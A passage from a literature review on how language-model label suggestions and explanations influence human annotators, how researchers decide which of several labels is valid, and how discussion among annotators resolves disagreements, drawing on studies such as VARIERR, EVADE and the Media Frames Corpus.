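Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose, on average, 40% of the labels GPT-4 assigned to a quote. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the labels appeared. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the options were highlighted. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

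Majority voting also makes the change look larger than it was for individuals. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a certain label. At least three will then choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. A rise of 25 percentage points for each individual becomes a rise of 43 points for the group.

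The suggestions made GPT-4 look much more accurate, although its labels did not change. Schroeder and colleagues scored those labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. In a replication where Llama 3.1 70B supplied the suggestions, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unassisted annotators, so a second model would have been a poor substitute for an independent human check.

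Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's labels and 54 seconds without, although some of that time went on an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators who saw the labels also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But those questions used quotes on which nearly everyone had agreed in advance, so they could test whether people were still paying attention but not whether they were accepting doubtful labels.

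The choice of labels can also change what a study concludes. The label "Basing decisions on data" is for people who mention data, research or evidence when deciding whether to get vaccinated. Unassisted annotators gave it to four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list gave it to 19, and it tied for second place. A health department might draw different lessons about its public from those two results.

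GPT-4 had assigned that label to only 12 quotes, according to a table in the paper's appendix, so annotators must have applied it to at least seven quotes where GPT-4 had not suggested it. Seeing the label suggested for other quotes may have reminded them that it existed or broadened their idea of what it covered.

Reminders could help here, because people who must consider 20 labels for every quote will probably miss some. Across the 200 quotes, majorities of unassisted annotators chose 334 labels, while GPT-4 assigned 458. Some of GPT-4's extra labels may be valid ones that people overlooked, but others look doubtful. In one example, a speaker praises a local organization for its children's activities and says that people can get jobs there. GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers", which the scheme reserves for employers as a factor in health decisions, but the quote mentions no health decision.

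### What an explanation adds

Comparing brief and detailed explanations is one way to see what an explanation adds to a bare label. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as politically left, center or right before and after seeing GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation. The odds that someone would switch were about three times as high with a detailed explanation. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 10% of people had switched after a brief explanation, about 25% would have switched after a detailed one.

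A detailed explanation may be more persuasive because it looks thorough, or because it points to more of the article's wording and gives readers better reasons to switch. The threefold difference is compatible with both. Wang and colleagues also found that people became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the one assigned to the article's publisher. That confidence may be justified even when the labels differ, because a right-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article, and a reader who calls it neutral has not made a mistake.

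Length made little difference in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, but the arguments were supposed to be no longer than two sentences. In an older experiment, described in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) found that length mattered less than whether an explanation dealt with the alternative. Nine models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, chose the better of two arguments on the same side of a public debate and explained their choice. Crowdworkers then compared explanations of the same choice and said which was more persuasive.

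The most persuasive explanations tended to be contrastive, meaning they included criticism of the other argument. For example, two arguments opposed mandatory flu vaccination, one based on people's right to control their own bodies and the other on the risk that compulsion could make people distrust medicine. A contrastive explanation praised the first as a clear principle and described the second as valid but possibly less persuasive. Length was the next most important feature, and new information mattered least. Among explanations of similar length, only contrast was significantly more common in the persuasive group.

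Elaraby and colleagues then told a small version of Llama 2 to write two sentences supporting its choice and two against the alternative. GPT-4, the judge in this test, ranked the new explanations as more persuasive than the model's original ones. This suggests that a simple instruction can make a model more persuasive without making its choices better. They also found that the most persuasive models were not reliably the ones that agreed most with the human choice of argument, but that comparison included only seven models and could easily have missed a real relationship.

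The human results come from 204 comparisons, drawn from the 30 pairs of arguments on which all nine models agreed with the human annotators. They therefore don't show whether contrast also makes a model's explanation more persuasive when people would reject its choice. The crowdworkers reported only which explanation was more persuasive, not whether it had changed their own choice.

Showing why the other options fail is part of showing that an exam answer is right, but it can mislead readers when several labels are valid. For example, a quote about vaccines may concern both family and fear of the virus. An explanation that supports one label and rejects the other may lead a reader to drop a valid label, even if all the claims supporting the first are true.

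### Has judgment become worse?

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants used AI suggestions to help extract greenhouse gas emissions from corporate reports. If a participant replaces one figure with another, anyone can check the report to see which is correct. But when the rating of a right answer falls from 4.35 to 3.28, there is no comparable source to check.

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against people's unassisted answers. This comparison shows how far the suggestions moved people, but using the unassisted answers as the standard of good judgment would penalize a rater who gave a different one after remembering that police officers sometimes have to run for safety.

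At least 15 quotes gained the label "Basing decisions on data" when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions. If the speakers in those quotes cite research or evidence as a reason for their decision, the unassisted annotators had overlooked it and the suggestions made the labels better. Otherwise, the suggestions made them worse. The counts are the same either way, so to find out which happened, someone who hasn't seen the suggestions would have to read the quotes and decide which labels they support.

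## How do researchers establish that several labels are valid?

The people who decide which labels an item supports can also disagree. Researchers therefore need a way to tell a second valid label from a mistake before they can call a revision an error or an improvement.

The simplest rule is to count a label as valid if enough annotators choose it. When Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3, they counted any label that more than 20% of annotators had chosen. But a threshold like this can include common mistakes and exclude sound but unusual readings.

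### Asking annotators to judge the reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give reasons for their labels and then to judge those reasons. They used 500 natural language inference items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, with the labels "true", "false" and "open". The four new annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics.

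In the first round, four annotators worked alone, each choosing one or more labels per item and writing a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. In the second round, at least a month later, all four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the pairs for an item, including their own, without names. They could accept any number of explanations, even for different labels.

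An explanation is *self-validated* if its author accepts it in the second round, and *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. A label counts as an error only when none of the explanations for it is self-validated.

One text said that newspaper preprints, such as advertising inserts, might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The statement was "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

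| Label | Explanation (shortened) | Author in round two | Peers who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected it | 0 of 3 |
| Open | The text gives the lowest price, not the highest | Accepted it | 3 of 3 |
| Open | The text doesn't give the maximum cost | Accepted it | 3 of 3 |
| False | The text has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected it | 2 of 3 |

Only "open" is valid under the rule. "False" is an error because the person who wrote its explanation no longer accepted it, even though two of the three peers accepted it. If validity depended on the peers' judgments instead, the item would have two valid labels.

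Another item does have two valid labels. Tommy brings a picture down hard "on his head", and the statement is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators chose "true", and one of them also chose "open" because the head might be another man's. All three accepted the explanations for both "true" and "open". The fourth annotator chose "false" but rejected every explanation, including their own.

The table shows how many different labels remained across the 500 items. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha.

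| Labels counted | True | Open | False | Total | Per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from round one | 263 | 403 | 212 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| With a self-validated explanation | 210 | 380 | 159 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| With a peer-validated explanation | 177 | 335 | 130 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The self-validation rule classified 129 of the 878 labels (15%) as errors. The paper also describes 188 of the 500 items as "self-identified as errors", but 129 labels can belong to at most 129 items. The larger figure probably includes every item for which someone withdrew an explanation, even if the label remained valid under the rule.

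Many items kept more than one label, and a label's rarity was only a weak sign of error. A hundred crowdworkers had labeled the same items for an earlier dataset. Of the 100 labels they chose least often, only 35 were errors under the rule. For each of the other 65, an annotator had given a reason and still accepted it at least a month later.

### Is a withdrawn label a persuaded revision?

Annotators judged their own labels after reading everyone else's explanations, so they may have withdrawn some labels because they were persuaded. The annotator who chose and then withdrew "false" for the preprints had read in two explanations that the text gives no maximum price. Anyone can check this against the text, so the withdrawal looks legitimate.

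It is harder to tell why an annotator changed their mind in an item whose text says that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness. The statement to be judged was that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 wrote that the text leaves this open, and annotator 2 wrote that savoring implies delight. In the second round, annotator 1 rejected their own explanation and accepted annotator 2's. Annotators 3 and 4 accepted annotator 1's explanation and rejected annotator 2's. Annotator 1 may have thought harder about the word "savor" or may have been swayed by annotator 2's short, confident claim.

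"Open" stayed valid only because annotator 3 had also chosen it and still accepted their own explanation. Otherwise it would have counted as an error under the rule, even though two of annotator 1's three peers accepted the reason for it. Annotator 4's withdrawal of "false" in the same item is easier to judge, because they had argued that to savor something means to understand it, not to enjoy it, which is wrong by the dictionary definition.

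Two features of the procedure make persuasion less likely. The explanations were anonymous, so annotators had less reason to defer to a colleague. Annotators also didn't have to settle on one label, so someone who found a rival explanation convincing could accept its label and keep their own.

Peer judgments provide a partial check. Most of the explanations that authors withdrew for "true" and "false" had also failed with their peers, which suggests that they were poor. For "open", however, the published counts imply that authors withdrew 61 explanations, 35 of which had been accepted by a majority of peers. In these 35 cases, the author is most likely to have given up a sound label, although the author may also have seen a flaw that two peers missed.

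But the peers had read the same explanations, so a persuasive one could have swayed them along with the author. The rise in agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 doesn't rule this out, because agreement would rise whether annotators were discarding mistakes or giving in to each other. The further rise to 0.69 is almost automatic, since peer validation removes explanations that most of the other annotators don't accept.

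Separating these causes would have required a comparison group of annotators who reread only their own explanations. They would have withdrawn some anyway. For example, one annotator had defended "true" for an item about Jesuits in Asia by saying that "the speaker does not understand", which seems to belong to a different item. Without that comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 221 explanations were withdrawn because of what other people had written.

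The procedure also can't test labels that nobody proposed. Each of the 500 items had three possible labels, and the annotators proposed 878 of the 1,500, leaving 622 untested. A label can also fail because the only person who defended it wrote a bad explanation, even if a better explanation exists.

### Other ways to test a label

Jiang and colleagues had at least ten annotators label each of their 122 items and explain their choices, which produced 1,415 explanations. They did not run a second round, so nobody withdrew a label after reading someone else's argument.

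The people who chose the labels wrote these explanations, so they are better evidence of why people disagree than explanations written for an assigned label. They also seem to be better evidence than an expert's guess. Two linguists had earlier classified the likely reasons for disagreement on 110 of the items. When Jiang and colleagues classified the reasons again using the annotators' explanations, the two classifications agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30).

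In 16 cases, annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. In one, the text was about winter and the statement was "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator called the statement false because they took both sentences to be about the same season, and another because the text suggested that the speaker likes summer. A reader could accept one of these reasons and reject the other, so it is easier to judge a label together with a reason than by itself. But the annotators didn't judge each other's reasons, so the researchers had to identify misreadings themselves.

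Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, treat a label as valid, or "reasonable", if someone who would choose a different label can still accept some reasoning that leads to it. For example, suppose someone labels the post "But guess what? I'm sober" as joy. If a reader who takes the post as a complaint can still accept that its writer could be proud of not drinking, the joy label is reasonable.

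This test has two advantages over self-validation. A label doesn't fail because its author lost confidence in it, and the label doesn't need to be popular. But if the person rejects the first explanation, the definition allows someone to refine it until the person agrees, as long as the reasoning still leads to the label. With enough attempts, a skilled writer or a language model might persuade the person to accept a label that the item doesn't support.

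Chochlakis and colleagues ran this test on language models instead of people who disagreed. The model had to label a text that already appeared among the examples in its prompt, paired with the label under test. If the model gave a different label, the researchers treated the original as suspect. Six of their colleagues, all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, then judged whether emotion labels for tweets made sense, without seeing explanations for the labels.

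The raters found 25 of the 30 labels that GPT-4 repeated reasonable, but only 4 of the 30 it rejected by not repeating them. For the small version of GPT-4o, they found 42 of 60 repeated labels and 12 of 39 rejected labels reasonable, so about three in ten of its rejections were of labels the raters accepted. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B did not reliably separate reasonable labels from unreasonable ones. Chochlakis and colleagues warn that the model is "not an oracle" and suggest showing a suspect label to the annotator again instead of always replacing it.

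Experts can also label items without seeing any earlier answer. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used this method on examples from four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 first relabeled the examples. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors labeled the example independently, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They then discussed their disagreements, much as the coders of the Media Frames Corpus did.

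The two experts agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples before the discussion and on 93.2% after it. About 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. Many of these problems are easy to check, such as a generated sentence that gave a man a "twin father" where the source mentioned only a twin. Nahum and colleagues call the unresolved examples very few and say they may reflect real label variation. The percentages imply that about 15 of the 54 initial disagreements remained, more than a quarter.

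Experts who label this way can't be persuaded by an explanation they haven't seen, so their labels are useful for judging other people's revisions. The labels from before the discussion are the safer standard, because experts can persuade each other during a discussion. But the method was meant to find one correct label per example. It can't by itself show that two labels are valid, because when two experts disagree, both might be right or one might have made a mistake. The experts also checked only the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, so they would have missed any wrong label that the models agreed with.

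### Language models as judges

Human validation takes a lot of time. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Together, they spent about 20 minutes on each item.

A model can do the second round much more cheaply. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 score how well each human explanation supported its label. Of the 100 labels it scored lowest, 46 were errors under the self-validation rule, compared with 47 of the 100 labels whose explanations the fewest peers accepted and about 15 in a random 100. On a measure of the whole ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the peers (31.3 versus 46.5), and it still relied on explanations that people had written.

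In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 write explanations for each label on the same 500 items, then score their own explanations from 0 to 1. The instructions allowed the models to decline a label they couldn't reasonably justify, but three of the four defended practically every label for every item, and the fourth defended an average of 2.87 of the three labels per item.

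The models scored their explanations in different ways, including one at a time and together with their other explanations for the same item. Zuo and colleagues then dropped explanations that scored below a cut-off.

| Model | Average score, one at a time | Average score, together | Labels kept per item, one at a time | Labels kept per item, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 2.32 |
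| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 2.83 | 2.45 |

Every model scored its explanations lower when they appeared together than when each appeared alone. This resembles the comparison missing from the human study, and it suggests that an explanation can lose support just because others appear next to it. But people may react differently, and scoring a whole list at once is harder than scoring one explanation.

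The human annotators kept 1.50 labels per item, far fewer than the models in the table, though Qwen 2.5 7B came close, at 1.49, when it also saw the other models' explanations. But it did not reject the same labels as people did. The annotators had withdrawn only 17 of the 100 labels it scored lowest. Across all models and settings, this count ranged from 12 to 31.

Zuo and colleagues report that the models confirmed most of the labels that people had validated, but a judge that accepts nearly everything would do so whether or not it could recognize errors. They also trained small classifiers on the human data after removing the labels that models had flagged as errors. On one measure, this brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers per item, while removing the labels that people had withdrawn made the match worse. On a second measure, removing the flagged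 labels made the match worse in 23 of 24 comparisons. Both measures reward a classifier for predicting how many people choose a label, so neither tests whether the models are good at recognizing a valid label that few people choose.

### When a model certifies its own labels

Using the same model to write an explanation and to judge whether its label is valid is circular. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explanations by Llama 3.1 8B lead people to invalid labels, and determines which labels are valid by having the model score its own explanations one at a time. An average of 2.99 of the three labels per item pass this test, so almost no revision could count as an error, however bad the argument for it. The researcher would conclude that the model hardly ever misleads anyone. If the standard were instead the labels that the human annotators kept, half of the possible labels would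 count as invalid, and more of the same revisions could count as errors.

A stricter cut-off doesn't remove the problem. Zuo and colleagues still needed human labels, which they compared with the models' verdicts to choose their cut-offs. A second model is a safer judge, but it may share the first model's mistakes or favor its style. Palta and colleagues, for instance, suspected that OpenAI's models favored arguments written by GPT-4o.

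Asking many models doesn't establish which labels are valid either. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the instructions that human annotators had received and treated each response as a participant. Groups of models could produce a spread of labels similar to people's, but they also made idiosyncratic judgments and disagreed in different patterns than people did. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. So a model that reproduces the overall spread of human labels may still be wrong about which labels a particular item supports.

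The same circularity can arise with human judges. If they read a model's explanation before deciding whether its label is valid, a convincing explanation may lead them to approve the label. Readers who were merely persuaded by that explanation would then appear to have noticed a second valid answer. To avoid this, the judges need to decide which labels are valid from the item and the task's definitions before they see the explanation being tested.

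## What have studies of revised labels found?

Alonso del Barrio and colleagues studied whether people change a label after reading a model's explanation because the explanation is persuasive or because they notice that the article supports more than one frame. Ten annotators first chose one of 14 frames for each migration article and gave the sentences that supported it. The survey then locked these answers and showed Llama3-8B's explanation for the frame it had chosen. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation's arguments made sense. If they had chosen a different frame from the model, they also rated whether they would change their choice, from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and wrote down why.

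The researchers picked five articles on which the model agreed with the dataset's label and five on which it disagreed, and they didn't tell the annotators which were which. Together, the annotators chose three to six different frames for each article. Of their 100 choices, 36 matched the model's frame and 32 matched the dataset's.

| Article | Different frames chosen | Disagreed with the model | Explanation makes sense (average) | Would change frame (average) |
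|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 4.3 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 of 10 | 4.1 | 3.38 |
| 3 (GPS device) | 4 | 5 of 10 | 4.1 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 of 10 | 4.5 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 4.4 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 3.1 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 of 10 | 2.7 | 2.11 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 of 10 | 4.3 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 of 10 | 4.1 | 1.33 |

Willingness to change ranged from 1.33 to 4.33, but each extreme came from only three people. Among people who disagreed with the model, the 64 answers averaged 2.9, close to the middle of the scale.

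The paper doesn't report how many people would have changed their frame, but the number can be estimated from the averages and standard deviations it gives. Every answer is a whole number from 1 to 5, so only a few sets of answers can produce a given average and standard deviation. For example, the three answers must have been 5, 5 and 3 for article 6, and 1, 1 and 2 for article 10. The same calculation for all ten articles shows that between 19 and 29 of the 64 answers were a 4 or a 5. So in roughly 30 to 45% of the cases where people disagreed with the model, they leaned toward adopting its frame.

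The GPS article was not one of those cases. Half the annotators had already chosen the legal frame before they saw the model's explanation for it. If the paper's table is right, the other five must have answered 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The paper contrasts the annotator who kept the moral frame with the one who "did reconsider" after thinking more about the legal consequences, but on those figures the second annotator can't have gone beyond the middle of the scale. The table may be wrong, because it gives this article an average rating of 4.1 for whether the explanation makes sense, while the text gives 3.7.

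### Sensible explanations that didn't change the answer

Alonso del Barrio and colleagues report that the explanations scored 4.1 out of 5 on average for making sense. The ten averages in their table have a mean of 3.9 and a median of 4.1, so the reported figure may be the median.

Both figures are about a point higher than the average willingness to change. Part of this gap arises because different people answered the two questions. All ten annotators rated whether an explanation made sense, including those who had already chosen the model's frame. The ratings for article 10 averaged 4.1, but they were sharply split and must have been seven 5s, one 4 and two 1s. Seven people had apparently chosen the model's frame, and they probably gave the seven 5s.

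People who disagreed with the model also rated its explanations higher for making sense than they rated their own willingness to change. Even if all 36 ratings from people who shared the model's frame were 5s, the other 64 would average 3.3 for making sense, compared with 2.9 for willingness to change. Articles 5 and 7 can be compared directly because nobody had chosen the model's frame and the same ten people answered both questions. Their average ratings for making sense and willingness to change were 3.6 and 3.0 on Article 5, and 3.1 and 2.1 on Article 7.

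Annotators didn't adopt a frame merely because the argument for it sounded reasonable. They could call an argument sensible and keep their own frame without contradicting themselves. Someone who thought the article on the GPS device had a legal side but was mainly about saving lives could accept every claim in the model's explanation except its conclusion about which frame was the main one. Annotators had also just picked out evidence for their own frame, which may have made them more reluctant to give it up.

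That is some evidence against the idea that any fluent explanation can change people's answers, but it reveals little about the people who were willing to change. For article 5, for example, the average answer was exactly 3, although nobody had chosen the model's frame unprompted. The explanation may have drawn attention to a frame that ten people had overlooked, or it may have made an unsuitable frame seem suitable.

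### Why the question stays open

The written reasons were meant to show why people changed their labels, but Alonso del Barrio and colleagues don't report how many annotators gave each kind of reason and quote only the two comments on the GPS article. A tally would have helped, though people don't always know what changed their minds. Someone swayed by an explanation's tone might sincerely write that it made them think about the law.

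The paper draws two conclusions from annotators saying they would change their labels after reading the model's explanations. It suggests that the model can help annotators by offering perspectives they hadn't considered, and it warns that their willingness to change shows how vulnerable human judgment is. Both may be true, but the study can't establish how often each happens. It had no group that reconsidered their labels without an explanation, and it didn't test explanations for frames deliberately chosen because the article didn't support them. The question about changing labels was also hypothetical, so nobody submitted a new one.

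The paper doesn't separate the five articles on which the model agreed with the dataset's label from the five on which it didn't, but its table allows a partial comparison. For article 4, seven of the ten annotators chose the dataset's frame and seven chose the model's. Each annotator could choose only one frame, so the two must be the same. By the same reasoning, they were the same for articles 6 and 10. For articles 3 and 5, the counts for the two frames differ so much that the frames can't have been the same.

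Willingness to change averaged 3.0 for the three articles where the model matched the dataset's label and 2.8 for the two where it didn't. These averages come from only 9 and 15 answers, too few to show whether the dataset's label made any difference.

### How the corpus treats rejected frames

The labels come from the Media Frames Corpus, for which Card and colleagues also had people revise their choices. They employed 19 undergraduates over three stages. In the first, most articles had a single annotator, who received little feedback. In the second, at least two people labeled each article, and weekly meetings covered the frames they most often disagreed about. In the third, the annotators returned to immigration with clearer guidelines, and pairs discussed their disagreements.

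Agreement on the immigration articles was significantly higher in the third stage than in the first, although only one annotator had worked on both stages. Card and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that some of the early disagreement came from unclear rules or lack of practice. Training can remove that kind of disagreement without anyone arguing for a particular label.

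Other disagreements remained after the training. A sentence in a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial said that critics of illegal immigration could make cogent arguments for tighter, well-enforced policies. One annotator labeled it policy prescription and another labeled it public opinion. Both labels fit, because the sentence describes a policy and also reports what a group of people think. The same two annotators agreed completely on which passages were economic.

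Card and colleagues treat the remaining disagreements as information about how different audiences read the news. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues take this to mean that the frame a pair rejected was not necessarily wrong, because the pair may only have decided it wasn't the primary one.

Card and colleagues also tested whether different pairs of annotators would settle disagreements the same way. They took three sets of 100 immigration articles, each set labeled by a different pair. The original pair and a new pair then each settled the original pair's disagreements. The new pair saw the two original choices but could pick any frame. Agreement between the original and new pairs averaged 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha.

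If the original annotators had agreed on an article, the test counted their frame for both pairs, which may make the process look more reliable at settling disputes than it is. Suppose they agreed on 60 of the 100 articles. The two pairs could then disagree on half of the other 40 and still match on 80 out of 100. Seeing the original choices may also have steered the new pair toward one of those two frames. The test therefore shows that the procedure gives fairly repeatable labels, but not that the discussions found the better frame or that the person who gave way had a good reason.

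### One annotator and four models

In more recent work, a person revised labels after seeing labels from several models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, studied 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about the food that stores must stock to accept SNAP, a federal program that helps people on low incomes buy food. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium.

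All four models were over 90% accurate at saying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when they described its main argument in their own words, all four agreed on the theme for only 1.4% of comments. Agreement rose to 29.9% when they chose from a fixed list of 17 categories. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides differences in interpretation without resolving them. The 14 frames may also hide differences, since two annotators who choose "morality" could have different moral concerns in mind.

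For 40 of the comments, one human annotator and the four models each wrote a label and picked a supporting quote, without seeing each other's work. Each model then saw all four models' labels and answered again. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, with a short quote for each idea, and could keep the original label, adopt one of the models' labels or write a new one. The models never saw the annotator's labels.

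| Who revised | Kept the same theme | Moved to another's first-round theme | Moved to a new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The annotator changed themes for 21 of the 40 comments, more than any model did. Nine of those changes were to a theme that no model had proposed in the first round, so they don't look like simple copying. However, the annotator had also seen the models' second-round labels, which the table doesn't count as existing themes, so some of the nine may have come from those labels.

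The numbers also depend on which labels count as the same theme. Najera and colleagues grouped similar wordings with software and then merged some groups by hand. Llama appeared to change themes in 60% of cases before the manual merging and 42.5% afterward. The researchers give no equivalent figure for the annotator. It is also unclear how much the other labels caused the models' changes, because the researchers used a setting that varies the models' output and didn't have the models try again without those labels.

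The annotator's comments are more informative than the totals. A convenience store worker opposed the rule because keeping a set number of perishable items on display would lead to waste. The annotator first wrote that the rule would restrict stores' ability to operate, then changed this to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores", crediting a model's label for the idea. The new label is a more precise description of what is wrong with the rule, and the worker's complaint about waste supports it.

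In another revision, the annotator broadened a label from the health of less-affluent people to the health of the population. The text was by a dietetic intern who supported the rule because millions of families couldn't improve their health "due to financial limitations and lack of access to healthy foods". A quote chosen by one of the models convinced the annotator that the first label was too narrow. The change has a basis in the text, since the intern mentions access as well as money. But the first label was also defensible, and the new one omits that the intern was writing about families who struggle to get healthy food.

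Seeing other labels sometimes led to more varied labels. One short comment praised the rule for bringing fresh food to "food deserts", areas with few places to buy it. All four models first gave labels about access to food or healthy food. In the second round, Mistral switched to food deserts and Llama to food equity, which raised the number of distinct themes from two to four. The annotator only reworded the original label. If revision only meant giving in to the majority, the labels should have become more similar.

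For a letter about rural Wisconsin, the annotator kept the label "food insecurity" even though the models preferred labels about access, explaining that insecurity was the slightly broader idea. The instructions had encouraged this independence by warning that models could agree on a wrong or incomplete label and by asking the annotator to give a reason for keeping or changing the label.

The annotator saw labels and quotes but no explanations, so a fluent argument can't have caused these revisions. A quote also directs the reader back to the comment, which makes legitimate reconsideration more likely. The list still created some pressure to conform, because it named the models behind each idea and put the most popular ideas first. Najera and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether the revised labels were better. Because there was only one annotator, the cases show what can happen but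 not how often it does.

### When people discuss their disagreements

Studies of discussion between people have used clearer comparisons. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the task's rules, a country's president counted as having lived there, but someone who only worked in a city didn't. Workers who disagreed with an earlier worker read that person's argument and could then change their own answers.

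In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. The revision rate alone would not have shown this. The researchers then kept only workers whose written reasons were complex enough according to a readability formula, and used their arguments. Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%, though some of the gain may have come from removing weaker workers. The filter worked because people who wrote complex arguments also tended to reason well. It would help little with language models, which can write complex sentences in support of any answer.

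Letting people reply to each other seems to help more. In *Cicero* (2019), live discussion raised accuracy on a similar task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems. On a word-association game, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. According to *Cicero*, some misconceptions become apparent only after several turns. The annotators of the migration articles, by contrast, couldn't ask Llama3-8B why it had ignored the moral frame.

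All of these tasks had right answers. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared one such task with a more subjective one. Some crowdworkers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place, and others judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. The researchers put workers who disagreed into groups of three, with one dissenter in each. After two rounds of discussion, everyone privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", an option that let them acknowledge another reading without adopting it.

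The main experiment involved 316 people. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion. In one, 24 people only looked at the item again, and in the other, 26 people also saw who disagreed with them. Neither group's new answers were significantly more accurate than people's original answers on the task about places, while discussion improved accuracy significantly. This suggests that the exchange of reasons explains the improvement, rather than a second look or knowing that others disagreed. However, the comparison groups were small and the analysis left out every answer that people had changed to "irresolvable", which weakens this evidence.

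For sarcasm, Schaekermann and colleagues could measure whether groups agreed, but not whether their answer was right. Across both tasks, groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of those in an otherwise similar group where nobody did. But people named the cause after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree. Once the analysis allowed for these causes, sarcasm cases were no less likely to end in agreement than cases about places.

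In their comments, some workers said they reached agreement by going back to the definition of living in a place. Others said they had noticed an overlooked detail or realized they had assumed something the sentence didn't say. Another person could check these reasons for revising. Where groups failed to agree about sarcasm, one worker wrote that "it depends on how people view sarcasm", which suggests that more argument wouldn't have helped.

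Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than the others. On the task about places, those groups were more likely to be right, perhaps because the talkative member had understood the rules. This pattern is less reassuring when several labels are valid, because one determined member could produce agreement by wearing the others down, and a language model can easily write more than anyone it argues with.

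People showed little sign of simply giving in to the majority. When two people faced one dissenter, the group adopted the majority's answer about half the time. The other cases include groups that never agreed, so dissenters did not win all of them.

Before the discussions, workers had predicted how much others would disagree about each item. Their predictions were better than chance for places but not for sarcasm. People often can't tell that an item has a second reading, so an explanation that points it out can be useful even when their first answer was valid. The annotators in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues could accept both labels when an item had a second reading, but someone who must choose a single frame can't.

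Schaekermann and colleagues recommend different rules for tasks with several valid interpretations. Participants should defend their reading and change it only under certain conditions, such as when someone points out a false assumption or faulty logic. By that standard, the annotator who thought more about the legal consequences of the GPS device had no reason to drop the moral frame, because the explanation hadn't exposed a mistake in it.

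A discussion can also produce a guideline instead of a label. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagree about an item explain the criteria they used and then write a guideline for similar cases. For the GPS article, they might decide whether helping people cross a border without permission belongs under legality, crime or morality. This would make later labels more consistent and show what the participants had agreed to change. But the guideline would be a convention, so readers who had labeled the article differently earlier would not have been wrong.

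## What experiment would separate persuaded revisions from legitimate ones?

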